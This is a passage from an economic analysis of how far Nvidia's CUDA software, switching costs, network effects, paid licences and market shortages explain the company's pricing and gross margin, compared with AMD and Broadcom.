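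### List prices, negotiated prices and clouds

A seller that must charge everyone the same price can't collect the full $46,000 from small buyers without losing large ones. Suppose a chip costs Nvidia $8,000 to make, and the market has one buyer of 200,000 chips and a hundred buyers of 1,000 each. At a list price of $46,000, Nvidia would sell only to the small buyers and earn $3.8 billion. At $26,100, it would sell to everyone and earn $5.4 billion. Nvidia would therefore choose the lower price, and the large buyer's ability to leave would save every small buyer $19,900 per chip. The higher price would earn more only if the small buyers together wanted more than about 182,000 chips.

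Negotiation removes this protection. If Nvidia could charge each buyer the most it would pay, Nvidia would earn $7.4 billion. Orders worth billions of dollars are normally negotiated, and Nvidia doesn't publish prices for its data-centre systems, so outsiders can't tell how much more small buyers pay. Discounts for large orders could reflect lock-in, but they could also reflect lower selling costs or bargaining strength.

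When a supplier raises the price of every chip, customers buy fewer chips than they could use profitably. *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs and Non-Linear Pricing* (Gabrielsen and Vagstad, 2002) shows that this loss disappears if suppliers can charge a fixed sum as well as a price per unit. In a negotiated contract, Nvidia could in principle collect the small buyer's $20 million as a fixed payment and charge a low price for each additional chip. Lock-in would then move money from the customer to Nvidia without reducing the number of chips in use.

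Many small companies rent chips from a cloud provider, which buys in bulk. If several clouds rent out the same Nvidia chips, a customer can move between them without rewriting its kernels, so competition will force the clouds to pass on much of any bulk discount. But the cloud may have little bargaining power with Nvidia. If it rents 200,000 chips to 200 companies, each with a switching cost of $20 million, replacing the chips would impose $4 billion of costs on its customers, or $20,000 per chip. The cloud will therefore pay Nvidia almost as much as the small companies would have paid directly.

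A hyperscaler buys chips both for its own models and to rent to customers. It controls the code for its own models and can spread the cost of moving that code to another supplier's chips over a huge number of chips. The chips it rents out have to run its customers' programs. It may therefore be able to bargain hard over chips for its own models and still pay a lot for the ones it rents out, unless it can buy them all under one contract.

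### Early bargains and later profits

In *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs*, Klemperer (1987) studied products that are identical until a customer buys one. The cost of switching then makes them different for that customer, and prices can rise as high as if the sellers had colluded. Because sellers know this, they compete hard for customers while the market is young.

Farrell and Klemperer's simplest model shows how this competition can return the later profit to buyers. A customer buys one unit in each of two periods, from either of two equal suppliers. Suppose each unit costs $10,000 to make and switching suppliers costs the customer $5,000. In the second period, the existing supplier can charge just under $15,000, because switching to a rival that sells at cost would bring the customer's total to $15,000. The price formula gives the same result for equal chips and an order of one.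 Both suppliers foresee the extra $5,000, so they bid the first-period price down to $5,000. The customer pays $20,000 in total, the same as it would have paid without a switching cost.

Nvidia gave CUDA away and paid for its development for years before AI brought in much money. This only partly resembles an early discount that offsets higher prices later, because the students and scientists who received the software are mostly not the companies that now pay for Blackwell racks. Competition returns the profit from switching costs to buyers only if at least two suppliers bid for the same customer, and a company that chose Nvidia because its engineers already knew CUDA may never have received a competing bid.

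### Repeat purchases

Nvidia can't collect the whole switching cost with every order from a customer that thinks ahead, because AI companies buy chips again and again. If the buyer of 1,000 chips expects to pay $20 million extra in every generation, it will save money by paying $20 million once to switch.

Farrell and Klemperer model a market that new suppliers can enter freely. New suppliers price their product φδ*s* below cost to win customers, and established suppliers charge (1 − φδ)*s* above cost, where φ is the chance that a customer still buys in the next round, δ is the present value of a dollar earned then, and *s* is the switching cost per unit. If φ and δ are both 0.9 and *s* is $20,000, an established supplier can charge $3,800 above cost per chip in each round, instead of $20,000. Over the customer's expected lifetime, these markups are worth $20,000 today, so the supplier collects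 the switching cost only once. Biglaiser, Crémer and Dobos reach a similar result for a dominant company that faces new competitors in every period. If all its customers have the same switching cost, its total profit is the same as if there had been only one period.

In the example, a new supplier would have to sell each chip for $16,200 less than it cost to make. With a production cost of $8,000, it would be paying the customer $8,200 to take each chip. Few companies would do this, partly because the payments would attract customers who will never buy again. A rival could instead rewrite the customer's kernels at its own expense, which lowers *S* directly and is useful only to a company that wants to switch.

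Nvidia can collect more than this if the switching cost recurs. A company that moves to another supplier has to retune its kernels for each later generation of chips, but it would have had to do the same on Nvidia's chips, so *S* should include only the difference in cost. Nvidia can also collect more from customers that consider only their next order.

A company that has ported its software to another supplier's chips can bargain harder with Nvidia afterwards. Farrell and Klemperer distinguish the costs of learning a new product, which a customer incurs once, from costs that recur with every change of supplier. Porting software is largely a learning cost, because the old CUDA version still exists and the company can maintain both. It then has two possible suppliers for its next order. For the buyer of 200,000 chips, a 1% discount on $26,100 per chip is worth $52 million, so spending $20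 million on a second version of its software could pay off even if it stayed with Nvidia.

### Competition for new customers

A supplier with many dependent customers must choose between charging them a high price (harvesting) and charging a low price to win new customers and profit from them later (investing). Investing is more attractive in a growing market because there are more new customers relative to existing ones.

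This reasoning implies that Nvidia should price low, but it earned a large margin even on its new business. Its quarterly revenue doubled in the year to October 2026, so about half of the final quarter's revenue was growth. If Nvidia had sold that half at cost, its gross margin could not have exceeded 50%, but it was about 75%. Much of the growth came from existing customers, and the figures don't show what newcomers paid. Still, they make it hard to attribute the margin mainly to locked-in customers, and suggest that newcomers are also paying for better or scarce chips.

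Farrell and Shapiro (1988), in *Dynamic Competition with Switching Costs*, found that a supplier with dependent customers typically concentrates on them and leaves new buyers to its rival. The high prices it charges existing customers create room for another company to enter the market. In *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (2005), Klemperer attributes this pattern to a "fat-cat" effect, in which a company with many customers gains more from charging them high prices than from winning new ones, so large market shares tend to shrink.

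Nvidia has not followed this pattern so far. Newer AI clouds such as CoreWeave and Nebius run its systems, although they could have started with another company's. One reason a large supplier may keep winning, according to Farrell and Klemperer, is that large economies of scale or network effects can reverse the fat-cat effect. Google's TPUs and the other hyperscalers' chips partly fit the theory, because their makers began with workloads they controlled and didn't have to persuade Nvidia's small customers to leave.

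Customers who think ahead can weaken price competition. In *The Competitiveness of Markets with Switching Costs*, Klemperer (1987) points out that they know a supplier with a larger market share will charge more later, so an early price cut attracts them less. A rival that offers cheap chips today therefore has to convince buyers that the next generation will also be cheap. A contract that fixes prices for several generations could do this. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that switching costs usually raise prices overall, and lower them mainly when buyers expect a price cut to last longer than their own preferences. If suppliers could commit to all future prices and quality, they would compete over the customer's total lifetime cost, and switching costs would give them no extra market power.

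### How buyers attract software for one another

A company with no CUDA code has a switching cost of zero, but other companies' choices still affect it by attracting more libraries to Nvidia's chips. This indirect network effect raises θ in the price formula.

Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, built a model of markets with such effects. A buyer will pay *r* + *v*(*y*), where *r* is the basic value of the product and *v*(*y*) is the extra value of belonging to a network that the buyer expects to have *y* users. If two suppliers' products are otherwise the same, both can make sales only if

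*p*₁ − *p*₂ = *v*(*y*₁) − *v*(*y*₂)

If buyers expect Nvidia's larger network to bring them software worth $5,000 more per chip, Nvidia can charge $5,000 more for an identical chip. In this model, buyers who expect a supplier to dominate will pay more for its product, which can make it dominate. The same costs and preferences can also lead to a market that several suppliers share, if buyers expect that instead.

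This makes quality hard to distinguish from lock-in. Each buyer pays the extra $5,000 for a real benefit and is free to leave. But all of them might be better off if they moved to another platform together, which no single buyer can arrange. Farrell and Klemperer call this a collective switching cost. A survey of individual companies' porting costs would not include it.

The effect depends on which users share a network. Katz and Shapiro include in a network everyone whose hardware can run the same software. A company that writes CUDA kernels shares a network with other users of Nvidia's GPUs. A company that stays within PyTorch also shares one with users of AMD's GPUs and other supported chips, so it benefits less from Nvidia's larger customer base. A hyperscaler that designs a chip for its own models may need few outside developers.

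Katz and Shapiro also found that companies with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even when it would benefit society, while small companies favour it. Consistent with this, Nvidia restricts the translation of CUDA programs, and AMD makes its version of PyTorch accept the name "cuda". NVLink Fusion fits the pattern less well because it partly opens Nvidia's system to other companies' chips.

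Chen (2014), in *How do Switching Costs Affect Market Concentration and Prices in Network Industries?*, modelled two suppliers in a market with both switching costs and network effects. Switching costs lowered prices when network effects were modest and buyers had a good alternative to both products, and generally raised prices otherwise. A hospital that can buy a finished AI service has such an alternative to buying accelerators. A laboratory that trains large models needs accelerators, and if it also depends on specialised CUDA libraries, switching costs are more likely to raise the price it pays.

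### Why Nvidia gives the software away

Nvidia could charge for CUDA and reduce the price of its chips, but this would not change the total that a customer with a fixed order would be willing to pay. A buyer willing to pay $46,000 per chip for 1,000 chips with free software would also be willing to pay $26,000 per chip plus a $20 million licence, since both come to $46 million.

The choice affects who uses the software. A student or an outside researcher may buy one cheap card and then write a library that thousands of companies use. A licence fee would discourage such people, and Nvidia would lose the increase in θ that their work brings. If all 7.5 million developers stayed and paid $1,000 a year, Nvidia would collect $7.5 billion a year. Its revenue is about $463 billion a year at its October 2026 rate, so a fee that weakened the software enough to lower prices by 1.6% would cancel the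 gain.

Charging for software through the chip's price also makes payment rise with use. A company that runs a library on 200,000 GPUs pays Nvidia far more than one that runs it on 1,000, and Nvidia doesn't have to inspect anyone's programs to calculate the bill. Nvidia also loses little when someone downloads CUDA and never buys another chip.

Other industries have divided the price between hardware and software differently. *A Survey of the Economic Role of Software Platforms in Computer-Based Industries* compares pricing in markets including personal computers, video games and mobile phones. Makers of game consoles have often sold the hardware cheaply and collected royalties on each game. Microsoft charged for Windows, while other companies made the computers. Nvidia makes both the hardware and the platform, so it can give developers free access to the platform and charge the companies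 that run their programs at scale.

The arrangement works only while the free software runs better on Nvidia's chips than on rivals'. If CUDA and its libraries ran equally well on AMD's chips, they would raise the value of both companies' products, and θ and *S* would fall. Nvidia would still pay to develop the software but could no longer recover the cost by charging more than AMD. Whether Nvidia can also use the arrangement to gain power over other software is a question of leverage and depends on different evidence.

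### When power or old chips set the limit

The formula assumes that a buyer can make up for weaker chips by installing more of them, which a data centre with a fixed electricity supply can't do. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) reports an argument by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that rival chips would be too expensive even if they were free. If Nvidia's system produces twice as many tokens per watt as a rival's, an operator that chooses the rival gives up half the revenue it could earn from each watt.

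This is a different comparison from the one between *Q* and θ*Q* chips. Suppose all chips use the same amount of power, the site is full, and a rival chip would bring in *r* dollars over its lifetime. The highest price becomes:

*p*ₙ = *p*ᵣ + (θ − 1)·*r* + *S*/*Q*

If θ is 2, *r* is $60,000 and the rival chip is free, a buyer with no switching cost would pay up to $60,000 for Nvidia's chip. The original formula would give only $10,000, and the difference is the value of the space and power that the weaker chip occupies. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the replacement of old chips, and argues that this opportunity cost eventually dominates at nearly all sites because power is limited.

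Huang's argument is about quality, although Litowitz and colleagues present it as a sign of how deep CUDA's lock-in goes. A company that had never written any CUDA code would make the same calculation. The argument also depends entirely on θ. If a rival chip produced as much per watt as Nvidia's, limited power would add nothing to Nvidia's price.

Nvidia's older chips also limit the price of its new ones, even for customers who can't leave CUDA. The older chips run CUDA, so a customer can buy them second-hand without paying *S*. Suppose power is plentiful and a new Nvidia chip does twice the work of a used one that costs $6,000. With *S* at zero, the original formula gives a ceiling of $22,000 for the new chip, far below the $46,000 that the small buyer would pay to avoid leaving Nvidia.

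Litowitz and colleagues stress this competition between a company and its own past sales, which the economist Ronald Coase analysed in 1972. They expect it to reduce Nvidia's margins as supply catches up and the second-hand market grows, but for now old chips are not cheap. In a conversation published by the Milken Institute (2026), Huang joked that GPUs Nvidia had sold four or five years earlier were rising in price "faster than good wine". If the used chip in the example cost $16,000 instead of $6,000, the ceiling for the new one would rise from $22,000 to $42,000, with no change in the software or the cost of leaving.

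### When rivals have sold out

If rivals have no chips to sell, a buyer can only pay Nvidia, wait or do without. If waiting is not worthwhile, the most it will pay is the revenue the chip can bring in minus the cost of running it. In the example, a rival chip would have brought in $60,000, so an Nvidia chip brings in $72,000. After subtracting $10,000 in running costs, a buyer would pay up to $62,000 for it. This maximum does not depend on *p*ᵣ or *S*, so it is the same for a new customer as for one with years of CUDA code, and the same per chip for a buyer of 200,000 chips as for a buyer of 1,000.

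The price buyers pay then depends on how they compete for the limited supply. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) reports that H100 prices rose from about $25,000 to more than $40,000 during the shortage of 2023. If those figures are roughly right, the price rose by at least 60%, and most of the increase must have been a scarcity rent, because the chip stayed the same and its software can't have improved by anything like as much.

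Nvidia may not receive all of that rent. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Huang denied that Nvidia gives chips to the highest bidder. According to SemiWiki's summary, he said that its quoted prices are final and don't rise with demand, and that customers whose data centres aren't ready may have to wait longer. If Nvidia's price is below what buyers would pay, some of the rent goes to companies that get chips early and resell them or lease them out. Nvidia can still set a high price in its initial quote.

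Shortages can also raise Nvidia's prices when rivals still have a few chips to sell. If the rival in the original example raises its price by $1,000, the most a buyer would pay for an Nvidia chip rises by $1,200, because each Nvidia chip replaces 1.2 of the rival's. Part of what looks like a premium for better software may therefore come from a shortage of wafers or memory that has made every company's chips more expensive.

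## What Nvidia earns from selling software directly

Nvidia charges separately for some of its software, including programs for running AI models, virtual desktops, factory simulations and self-driving cars. For a few years it also tried to rent out computing under its own name. In November 2024 its software, services and support brought in about 1% of revenue, and Nvidia has since stopped regularly reporting that figure to investors.

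### What the licences add to the free software

Nvidia's main paid software product is the NVIDIA AI Enterprise suite. NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists its main parts: NeMo, for adapting models to a company's needs and testing them; AI Blueprints, which are templates for AI agents; and NIM, for running models.

A NIM container holds a model, the software that runs it and everything that software depends on. An engineer downloads the container to a server with an Nvidia GPU and starts it. The container loads settings suited to that GPU and accepts requests through a standard web interface, so the company's other programs can use the model without any CUDA code. Without NIM, the engineer would have to choose a program such as vLLM or TensorRT-LLM, find compatible versions of the driver and libraries, and tune the settings. Members of Nvidia's developer programme can test NIM for free,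 but a company needs an AI Enterprise licence to use it in production.

Since a skilled team can build something similar from free parts, much of the licence fee pays for support. Nvidia gives subscribers security patches and maintains some versions for up to three years, which suits companies that don't want to keep changing a working system. Subscribers can report a fault at any hour and get a first reply within four hours, though support staff work only office hours unless the customer pays more. A hospital without GPU specialists may find this worth the money. Hyperscalers, Nvidia's largest chip customers, probably have the least reason to buy the suite because they already employ people who can do the work.

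Nvidia's vGPU software lets virtual machines share a GPU. Architects, for example, can use it to run demanding graphics programs on a server in another building. Each virtual machine needs a licence, and its graphics slow down without one.

Omniverse is software for 3D design and simulation. Foxconn, Toyota and TSMC are among the companies using it to build digital copies of factories, according to NVIDIA's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025).

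For cars, Nvidia sells a computer with its own operating system, DRIVE OS, along with software for automated driving, mapping and parking. Mercedes-Benz uses this technology in its new CLA. Under agreements with Mercedes-Benz and Jaguar Land Rover, Nvidia also expects a share of what drivers pay for software after buying the car.

### List prices and bundled licences

NVIDIA's *Pricing*, part of a licensing guide that the company last updated in January 2026, gives these prices for AI Enterprise:

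| Licence for one GPU | List price | Price for eligible universities and start-ups |
|---|---|---|
| One year | $4,500 | $1,125 |
| Three years | $13,500 | $3,375 |
| Five years | $18,000 | $4,500 |
| Permanent, with five years of support | $22,500 | $5,625 |
| Pay-as-you-go in a public cloud | $1 per hour | – |

A one-year subscription already cost $4,500 in February 2024, according to *Here are the main takeaways from Nvidia's earnings call*. Paying by the hour costs $8,760 for a GPU that runs all year, almost twice as much as the subscription, and includes only three support calls. Large cloud customers can negotiate their own price.

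A company must license every GPU in a server that hosts the software, so licences for an eight-GPU server cost $36,000 a year at list price, even if the software uses only one GPU. Nvidia also sells a combined licence for AI Enterprise and Omniverse Enterprise, which the reseller pi3g offers at €5,800 per GPU for a year, before tax.

Nvidia licenses vGPU per user. In the early 2020s it charged about $50 a year for an ordinary virtual desktop and $250 for a graphics workstation. It negotiates the price of vehicle software with each carmaker.

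Nvidia includes an AI Enterprise licence with some hardware. The H100 PCIe, H100 NVL and H200 NVL, which are cards for ordinary servers, come with five years, and the A800 40GB Active card comes with three. Nvidia's own Hopper-generation DGX systems also include the suite, but buyers of Blackwell DGX systems have to pay for it separately.

Each bundled subscription is tied to a specific card, and its term starts 90 days after Nvidia ships that card to the server maker. The customer still has to activate the subscription, so some may expire unused.

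Bundling also makes software revenue harder to interpret. Suppose a card would sell for $25,000 alone and a five-year subscription for $18,000, and Nvidia sells the two together for $30,000. If Nvidia divided the total in proportion to the separate prices, it would record about $12,600 as revenue from software and support, even if the customer wanted only the card. Nvidia may value the subscription below its list price, which would shrink the software share. Even then, its software revenue can rise because it sells more cards with bundled licences.

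### What Nvidia has disclosed about software revenue

Nvidia's management has usually described software sales as an annual run rate, which is the latest quarter's revenue multiplied by four.

| Date | What management said | What the figure covered |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Would reach a rate of $1 billion a year by January 2024 | Recurring software, support and services |
| February 2024 | Had reached $1 billion a year | Software and services |
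| August 2024 | Would approach $2 billion a year by January 2025 | Software, software as a service, and support |
| November 2024 | Was running at $1.5 billion a year and would pass $2 billion by January 2025 | Software, services and support |

The August wording comes from CapEdge, which publishes transcripts of Nvidia's earnings calls. "Software as a service" means software that customers use over the internet for a regular fee. The categories changed slightly from call to call, and management didn't explain how it counted bundled licences. The $2 billion was a forecast. If Nvidia met it, software and related services brought in about $500 million in the quarter ending in January 2025, or 1.3% of that quarter's $39.3 billion in revenue.

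Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, gave no software figure in her prepared remarks on the earnings calls of November 2025, February 2026 and May 2026. NVIDIA's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary* divides fiscal 2026 revenue among data centres, gaming, professional visualisation, cars and a small remainder, and each category can include both hardware and software. In May 2026 Nvidia replaced these categories with hyperscalers, other data-centre customers and devices outside data centres, according to NVIDIA's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). The new categories don't separate software either.

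On the same call, Kress reported more than $9 billion over twelve months from "physical AI", Nvidia's term for AI in robots, vehicles and factories, but she didn't say how much of that was software. The balance sheet includes deferred revenue, which is money customers have paid for things Nvidia hasn't delivered yet, but that figure combines software support with hardware support, cloud services and other items.

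Nvidia's older revenue categories give upper limits on sales of the individual software products within them. Its whole car business brought in $2.3 billion in fiscal 2026, or 1.1% of revenue, including chips. Professional visualisation brought in $3.2 billion, including the GPUs in workstations.

If software sales had grown as fast as the rest of the company since January 2025, they would now be about $5.9 billion a year. The actual figure could easily be higher or lower, because Nvidia sells AI Enterprise mainly to ordinary businesses, while much of the company's growth has come from hyperscalers and AI clouds.

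### DGX Cloud

Nvidia's most ambitious attempt to sell more than hardware was DGX Cloud, which it described to investors in February 2023. Customers would use a web browser to rent a complete AI system with AI Enterprise already installed. The computers would be in other companies' data centres, at first Oracle's and later Microsoft's and Google's. Prices started at $36,999 a month for an eight-GPU system, or about $6.30 per GPU per hour.

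To offer DGX Cloud, Nvidia sold GPUs to a cloud company, rented some of them back, and then rented that capacity to its own customers. It put about $13 billion into renting back its chips, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia rumored to focus DGX Cloud on own research*, and resold some of the capacity to companies such as the drug maker Amgen and the business software company ServiceNow.

The cloud companies gained Nvidia as a customer but risked losing other customers to it. A bank that signed up for DGX Cloud would deal with Nvidia's staff and pay Nvidia's prices, while Amazon or Microsoft supplied the building and electricity.

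DGX Cloud was also a risk for Nvidia because it competed with the hyperscalers, which are Nvidia's largest customers. At the October 2026 rate, hyperscalers spend about $240 billion a year with Nvidia. If the competition had led them to move 5% of that to their own chips, Nvidia would have lost about $12 billion a year in sales.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia restructures DGX Cloud team refocuses cloud efforts internally* describes the service's high prices, its uneven integration with customers' existing cloud tools, and support that was split between Nvidia and its hosts. Meanwhile, the hyperscalers were quickly cutting their prices for H100s.

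In September 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that Nvidia was doing less to attract businesses to DGX Cloud and would use it mainly for its own work. The article, Gardizy's *Nvidia Steps Back From Cloud Effort to Compete with AWS*, cited a person with direct knowledge of the situation. Nvidia denied changing its strategy. TechRadar's *Nvidia is reportedly reshuffling its cloud efforts to better combat growing competition* reported that Nvidia later moved the DGX Cloud team into its engineering organisation under Dwight Diercks, its head of software engineering.

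Nvidia now calls DGX Cloud its "internal cloud environment", and its researchers use it to develop open AI models and test new systems. The change of course is therefore clear, despite the earlier denial. The reason is less certain, since weak demand and the conflict with cloud customers could each explain it.

Nvidia now gives away software it develops on DGX Cloud, as it does with CUDA. It releases this software as DSX OS, a set of open-source programs that helps cloud companies run large Nvidia installations.

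### The effect on gross margin

Selling software can raise Nvidia's overall gross margin only if the software has a higher margin than the rest of the business. Suppose Nvidia has annual revenue *R* at a gross margin *m* and adds sales *s* at a margin *m*ₛ. Its overall margin changes by:

(*m*ₛ − *m*) × *s* / (*R* + *s*)

At the October 2026 rate, *R* is about $463 billion and *m* is 74.8%. Nvidia doesn't publish a margin for software, but 90% is a reasonable assumption because support is the main cost of serving another customer. Reselling rented computing is far less profitable because Nvidia pays the cloud company, so the table uses an assumed margin of 20%.

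| Added annual sales | Assumed margin | Change in company margin |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion of software | 90% | +0.07 points |
| $5 billion of software | 90% | +0.16 points |
| $22.5 billion of software | 90% | +0.70 points |
| $5 billion of rented computing | 20% | −0.59 points |

An extra $5 billion of software revenue a year would raise Nvidia's gross margin from 74.8% to just under 75%. It would add $4.5 billion to gross profit, or about 1.5% of current operating income, before any extra spending on sales and research.

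Nvidia would collect $22.5 billion if customers paid the suite's full one-year price for 5 million GPUs, the number in the data-centre projects it announced in a single quarter of 2025. That is very unlikely, because hyperscalers have little need for the suite and other large buyers can negotiate discounts. Even that much revenue would raise the margin by less than one percentage point.

A successful DGX Cloud would have lowered Nvidia's gross margin but could still have increased total profit. Computing that Nvidia rents for its own research counts as an operating expense, so using DGX Cloud internally doesn't lower gross margin.

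Hardware can change the margin much more than software can. For the quarter ending in January 2027, Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion, according to secwatch.observer, and a gross margin about three points lower than in the previous quarter. To offset that drop, it would have to sell roughly $28 billion of additional software that quarter, again at a 90% margin.

These sums exclude revenue from chips that Nvidia sells because the paid software exists. A hospital might buy its first GPU server only because Nvidia promises support, and most of that spending would count as hardware revenue.

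### How Broadcom's software business compares

Broadcom, an American company that makes networking chips and helps design Google's TPUs, reports its chips and software as separate segments. These were its results for the quarter that ended on 2 November 2025:

| Broadcom segment | Share of revenue | Gross margin | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 61% | 68% | 59% |
| Software | 39% | 93% | 78% |
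| Whole company | 100% | 78% | 66% |

These are Broadcom's adjusted margins, which leave out the cost of employees' share awards and of writing down technology it acquired with other companies. The second cost is large because Broadcom bought most of its software business, including VMware, which it acquired in 2023 for about $69 billion, counting debt.

Software raised Broadcom's gross margin to about 10 points above that of its chips. For software to make up the same share of Nvidia's revenue as it does of Broadcom's, Nvidia would have to sell almost $300 billion of it a year on top of its present sales.

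Nvidia and Broadcom, which owns VMware, earn money from software in different ways. VMware's main product lets one server do the work of several and runs on servers with many makers' chips, so Broadcom can't recover the cost of developing it through the price of its own chips and has to charge for the software. After buying VMware, Broadcom stopped selling permanent licences and moved customers to subscriptions, and many complained of steep price increases. VMware's customers face high switching costs, as CUDA's users do, but their bills show what they pay for the software, while CUDA's users pay for it in the price of Nvidia's chips.

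Nvidia's adjusted gross margin was 74.9% in the October 2026 quarter, about seven points above the margin on Broadcom's chips a year earlier. Software sales are far too small to explain that difference. The software Nvidia gives away may explain some of it, but so may faster chips, shortages and the kinds of chips each company sells. Much of Broadcom's AI business is custom chips for a few very large customers, which do part of the design themselves and can bargain hard over price.

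## How much of the gross margin software explains

Nvidia's gross margin is about 20 points higher than AMD's, and investors often treat the gap as the value of CUDA. The comparison looks natural because both companies design GPUs and pay TSMC to make them, but only Nvidia owns CUDA. AMD's gross margin for the quarter to September 2026 was 54%, or 56% on the company's adjusted basis, according to 凤凰网's *AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元同比增45%，数据中心营收增97%* (2026). The adjusted figure excludes the cost of writing down technology that AMD acquired with other companies, so it is fairer to compare it with Nvidia's adjusted 74.9%, which is 19 points higher.

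At the costs of the October 2026 quarter, Nvidia would have had to cut all its prices by 43% to lower its margin to 56%. If CUDA explained the whole gap between the two margins, customers would be paying 43 cents of every dollar for CUDA and nothing extra for faster chips, better networks or quicker delivery.

### What else separates Nvidia from AMD

Nvidia and AMD have different product mixes. Data-centre products made up about 93% of Nvidia's sales in the October quarter, by Blackwood's figures. They made up 64% of AMD's sales, up from 47% a year earlier, according to *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026), and that share includes a large server CPU business. AMD doesn't publish a gross margin for each business, but its businesses' operating margins differ widely.

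| AMD business, quarter to September 2026 | Revenue | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres (GPUs and server CPUs) | $8.5 billion | 34% |
| PCs and games | $3.7 billion | 15% |
| Embedded chips, for example for factories and telephone networks | $1.1 billion | 41% |

AMD's gross margin on AI chips is not much closer to Nvidia's than its company-wide average is, even though PC and console chips probably pull that average down. In 2024 AMD's finance chief, Jean Hu, told investors that its data-centre GPUs had a lower gross margin than the company average. AMD (2026) reported a gross margin of 54% for the last quarter of 2025, so the growth of its data-centre business since 2024 has not raised the average.

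Nvidia's data-centre revenue is almost 13 times AMD's. That volume mainly raises operating margin, because Nvidia can spread its research spending over more sales. It affects gross margin mainly through better terms from suppliers. If Nvidia pays 10% less for its goods than it would at AMD's size, losing that discount would lower its gross margin from 74.8% to 72%.

Networking has little direct effect on Nvidia's gross margin. If it brings in about a sixth of data-centre revenue and its margin is ten points above or below that of the GPUs, it changes the company's margin by less than two points. Its indirect effect is larger, because it raises the price a buyer will pay for each GPU.

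Nvidia also has better access to supply, but scarcity alone is unlikely to explain the gap between its margin and AMD's. According to Kerravala, Kress said in November that Nvidia's supply agreements run to the end of the decade, and Shilov puts its total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. A customer willing to use AMD's chips may buy Nvidia's because AMD can't get enough made. But a shortage should raise AMD's prices too, and AMD has a much lower margin even though it sells AI chips into the same market. Scarcity could explain more of the gap if AMD agreed its prices before the shortage became severe.

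CUDA probably lowers AMD's margin as well as raising Nvidia's. A challenger has to compensate customers for the cost of switching. In 2025 AMD did this by giving OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each if OpenAI bought enough of its chips. The gap between the two companies' margins therefore includes a discount on AMD's side and overstates what CUDA adds to Nvidia's prices.

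The same gap existed before AI mattered to either company. In 2015 AMD's gross margin was 27%, 29 points below Nvidia's 56% in its nearest financial year. Data centres then supplied only 7% of Nvidia's revenue, and most of its customers were gamers. Intel's margin that year was 63%, 36 points above AMD's, although both companies' main processors ran the same Windows and server software. Intel's costs are hard to compare with AMD's because Intel owned its factories. Even so, chip companies with equally compatible software can have very different margins because one sells better products on a larger scale.

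The AMD comparison shows that Nvidia has a large advantage, but it can't show that the advantage comes from CUDA. The gap between the two companies was larger when CUDA was worth much less.

### What changed in 2023

Comparing Nvidia's gross margin across years holds the company constant while everything else varies. The table covers each financial year since the first public CUDA development kit. The last column shows what the gross margin would have been if data-centre products had always earned a 77% margin and everything else 57%.

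| Fiscal year, ending in January | Gross margin | Data-centre share of revenue | Margin at constant 77% and 57% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 45.6% | – | – |
| 2009 | 34.3% | – | – |
| 2010 | 35.4% | – | – |
| 2011 | 39.8% | – | – |
| 2012 | 51.4% | – | – |
| 2013 | 52.0% | – | – |
| 2014 | 54.9% | – | – |
| 2015 | 55.5% | 7% | 58% |
| 2016 | 56.1% | 7% | 58% |
| 2017 | 58.8% | 12% | 59% |
| 2018 | 59.9% | 20% | 61% |
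| 2019 | 61.2% | 25% | 62% |
| 2020 | 62.0% | 27% | 62% |
| 2021 | 62.3% | 40% | 65% |
| 2022 | 64.9% | 39% | 65% |
| 2023 | 56.9% | 56% | 68% |
| 2024 | 72.7% | 78% | 73% |
| 2025 | 75.0% | 88% | 75% |
| 2026 | 71.1% | 90% | 75% |

CUDA was almost three years old when Nvidia finished fiscal 2010 with a gross margin of 35%. Faulty laptop chips and a recession had hurt its results. Some of the later recovery came from patents rather than products. From 2011 Intel paid Nvidia $264 million a year to license them, at almost no cost to Nvidia, and this income added more than three percentage points to the gross margin in fiscal 2012.

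Nvidia's gross margin first passed 70% in 2023, sixteen years after the CUDA development kit came out. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and companies rushed to buy GPUs. Between the quarter that ended in April 2023 and the one that ended in January 2024, Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from $4.3 billion to $18.4 billion and its gross margin rose from 64.6% to 76.0%. CUDA improved over those nine months, but not nearly enough to explain those increases.

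The last column of the table suggests that a shift in sales towards data-centre products explains the jump in gross margin in fiscal 2024 more simply than scarcity does. The calculation uses one constant margin for data-centre products and another for everything else, and it comes within about a point of the real figure in most years from 2017 to 2025, including fiscal 2024. Nvidia may have been earning about 77% on data-centre products well before the boom, when few people outside research laboratories were competing for them. In 2023 those products went from about half of its sales to more than three-quarters, and the average margin rose with their share.

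The fit is only suggestive, because the two margins are round numbers chosen to match the history, and Nvidia has never published the real ones. The calculation is far off in fiscal 2023, when Nvidia wrote down unsold stock worth about seven points of margin. It is off by four points in fiscal 2026, when a charge for unsellable China chips accounted for about half of the difference. At the height of the shortage, in the quarter that ended in April 2024, the margin reached 78.4%, about four points more than the mix of products would imply. Those four points are a rough sign of what the shortage added, although they could also reflect a better product, since Nvidia was replacing the A100 with the much faster H100.

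If data-centre GPUs have long earned more than gaming cards, CUDA can't be the whole reason, because both run it. Data-centre buyers earn money with their chips and will pay for more memory and faster connections. Nvidia's licence for its GeForce drivers also helps to keep the two markets apart. Since late 2017 it has barred most use in data centres, which stops companies from filling racks with cheap gaming cards. Software can therefore raise the margin through licence terms, independently of its quality and the cost of leaving CUDA.

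The history doesn't rule out a large role for CUDA either. Software that had existed for years could suddenly have become valuable when many more companies had profitable AI work to run on it. In that case, the margin would have depended on both the software and the surge in demand, and couldn't be attributed to either alone.

### What memory makers earn without a platform

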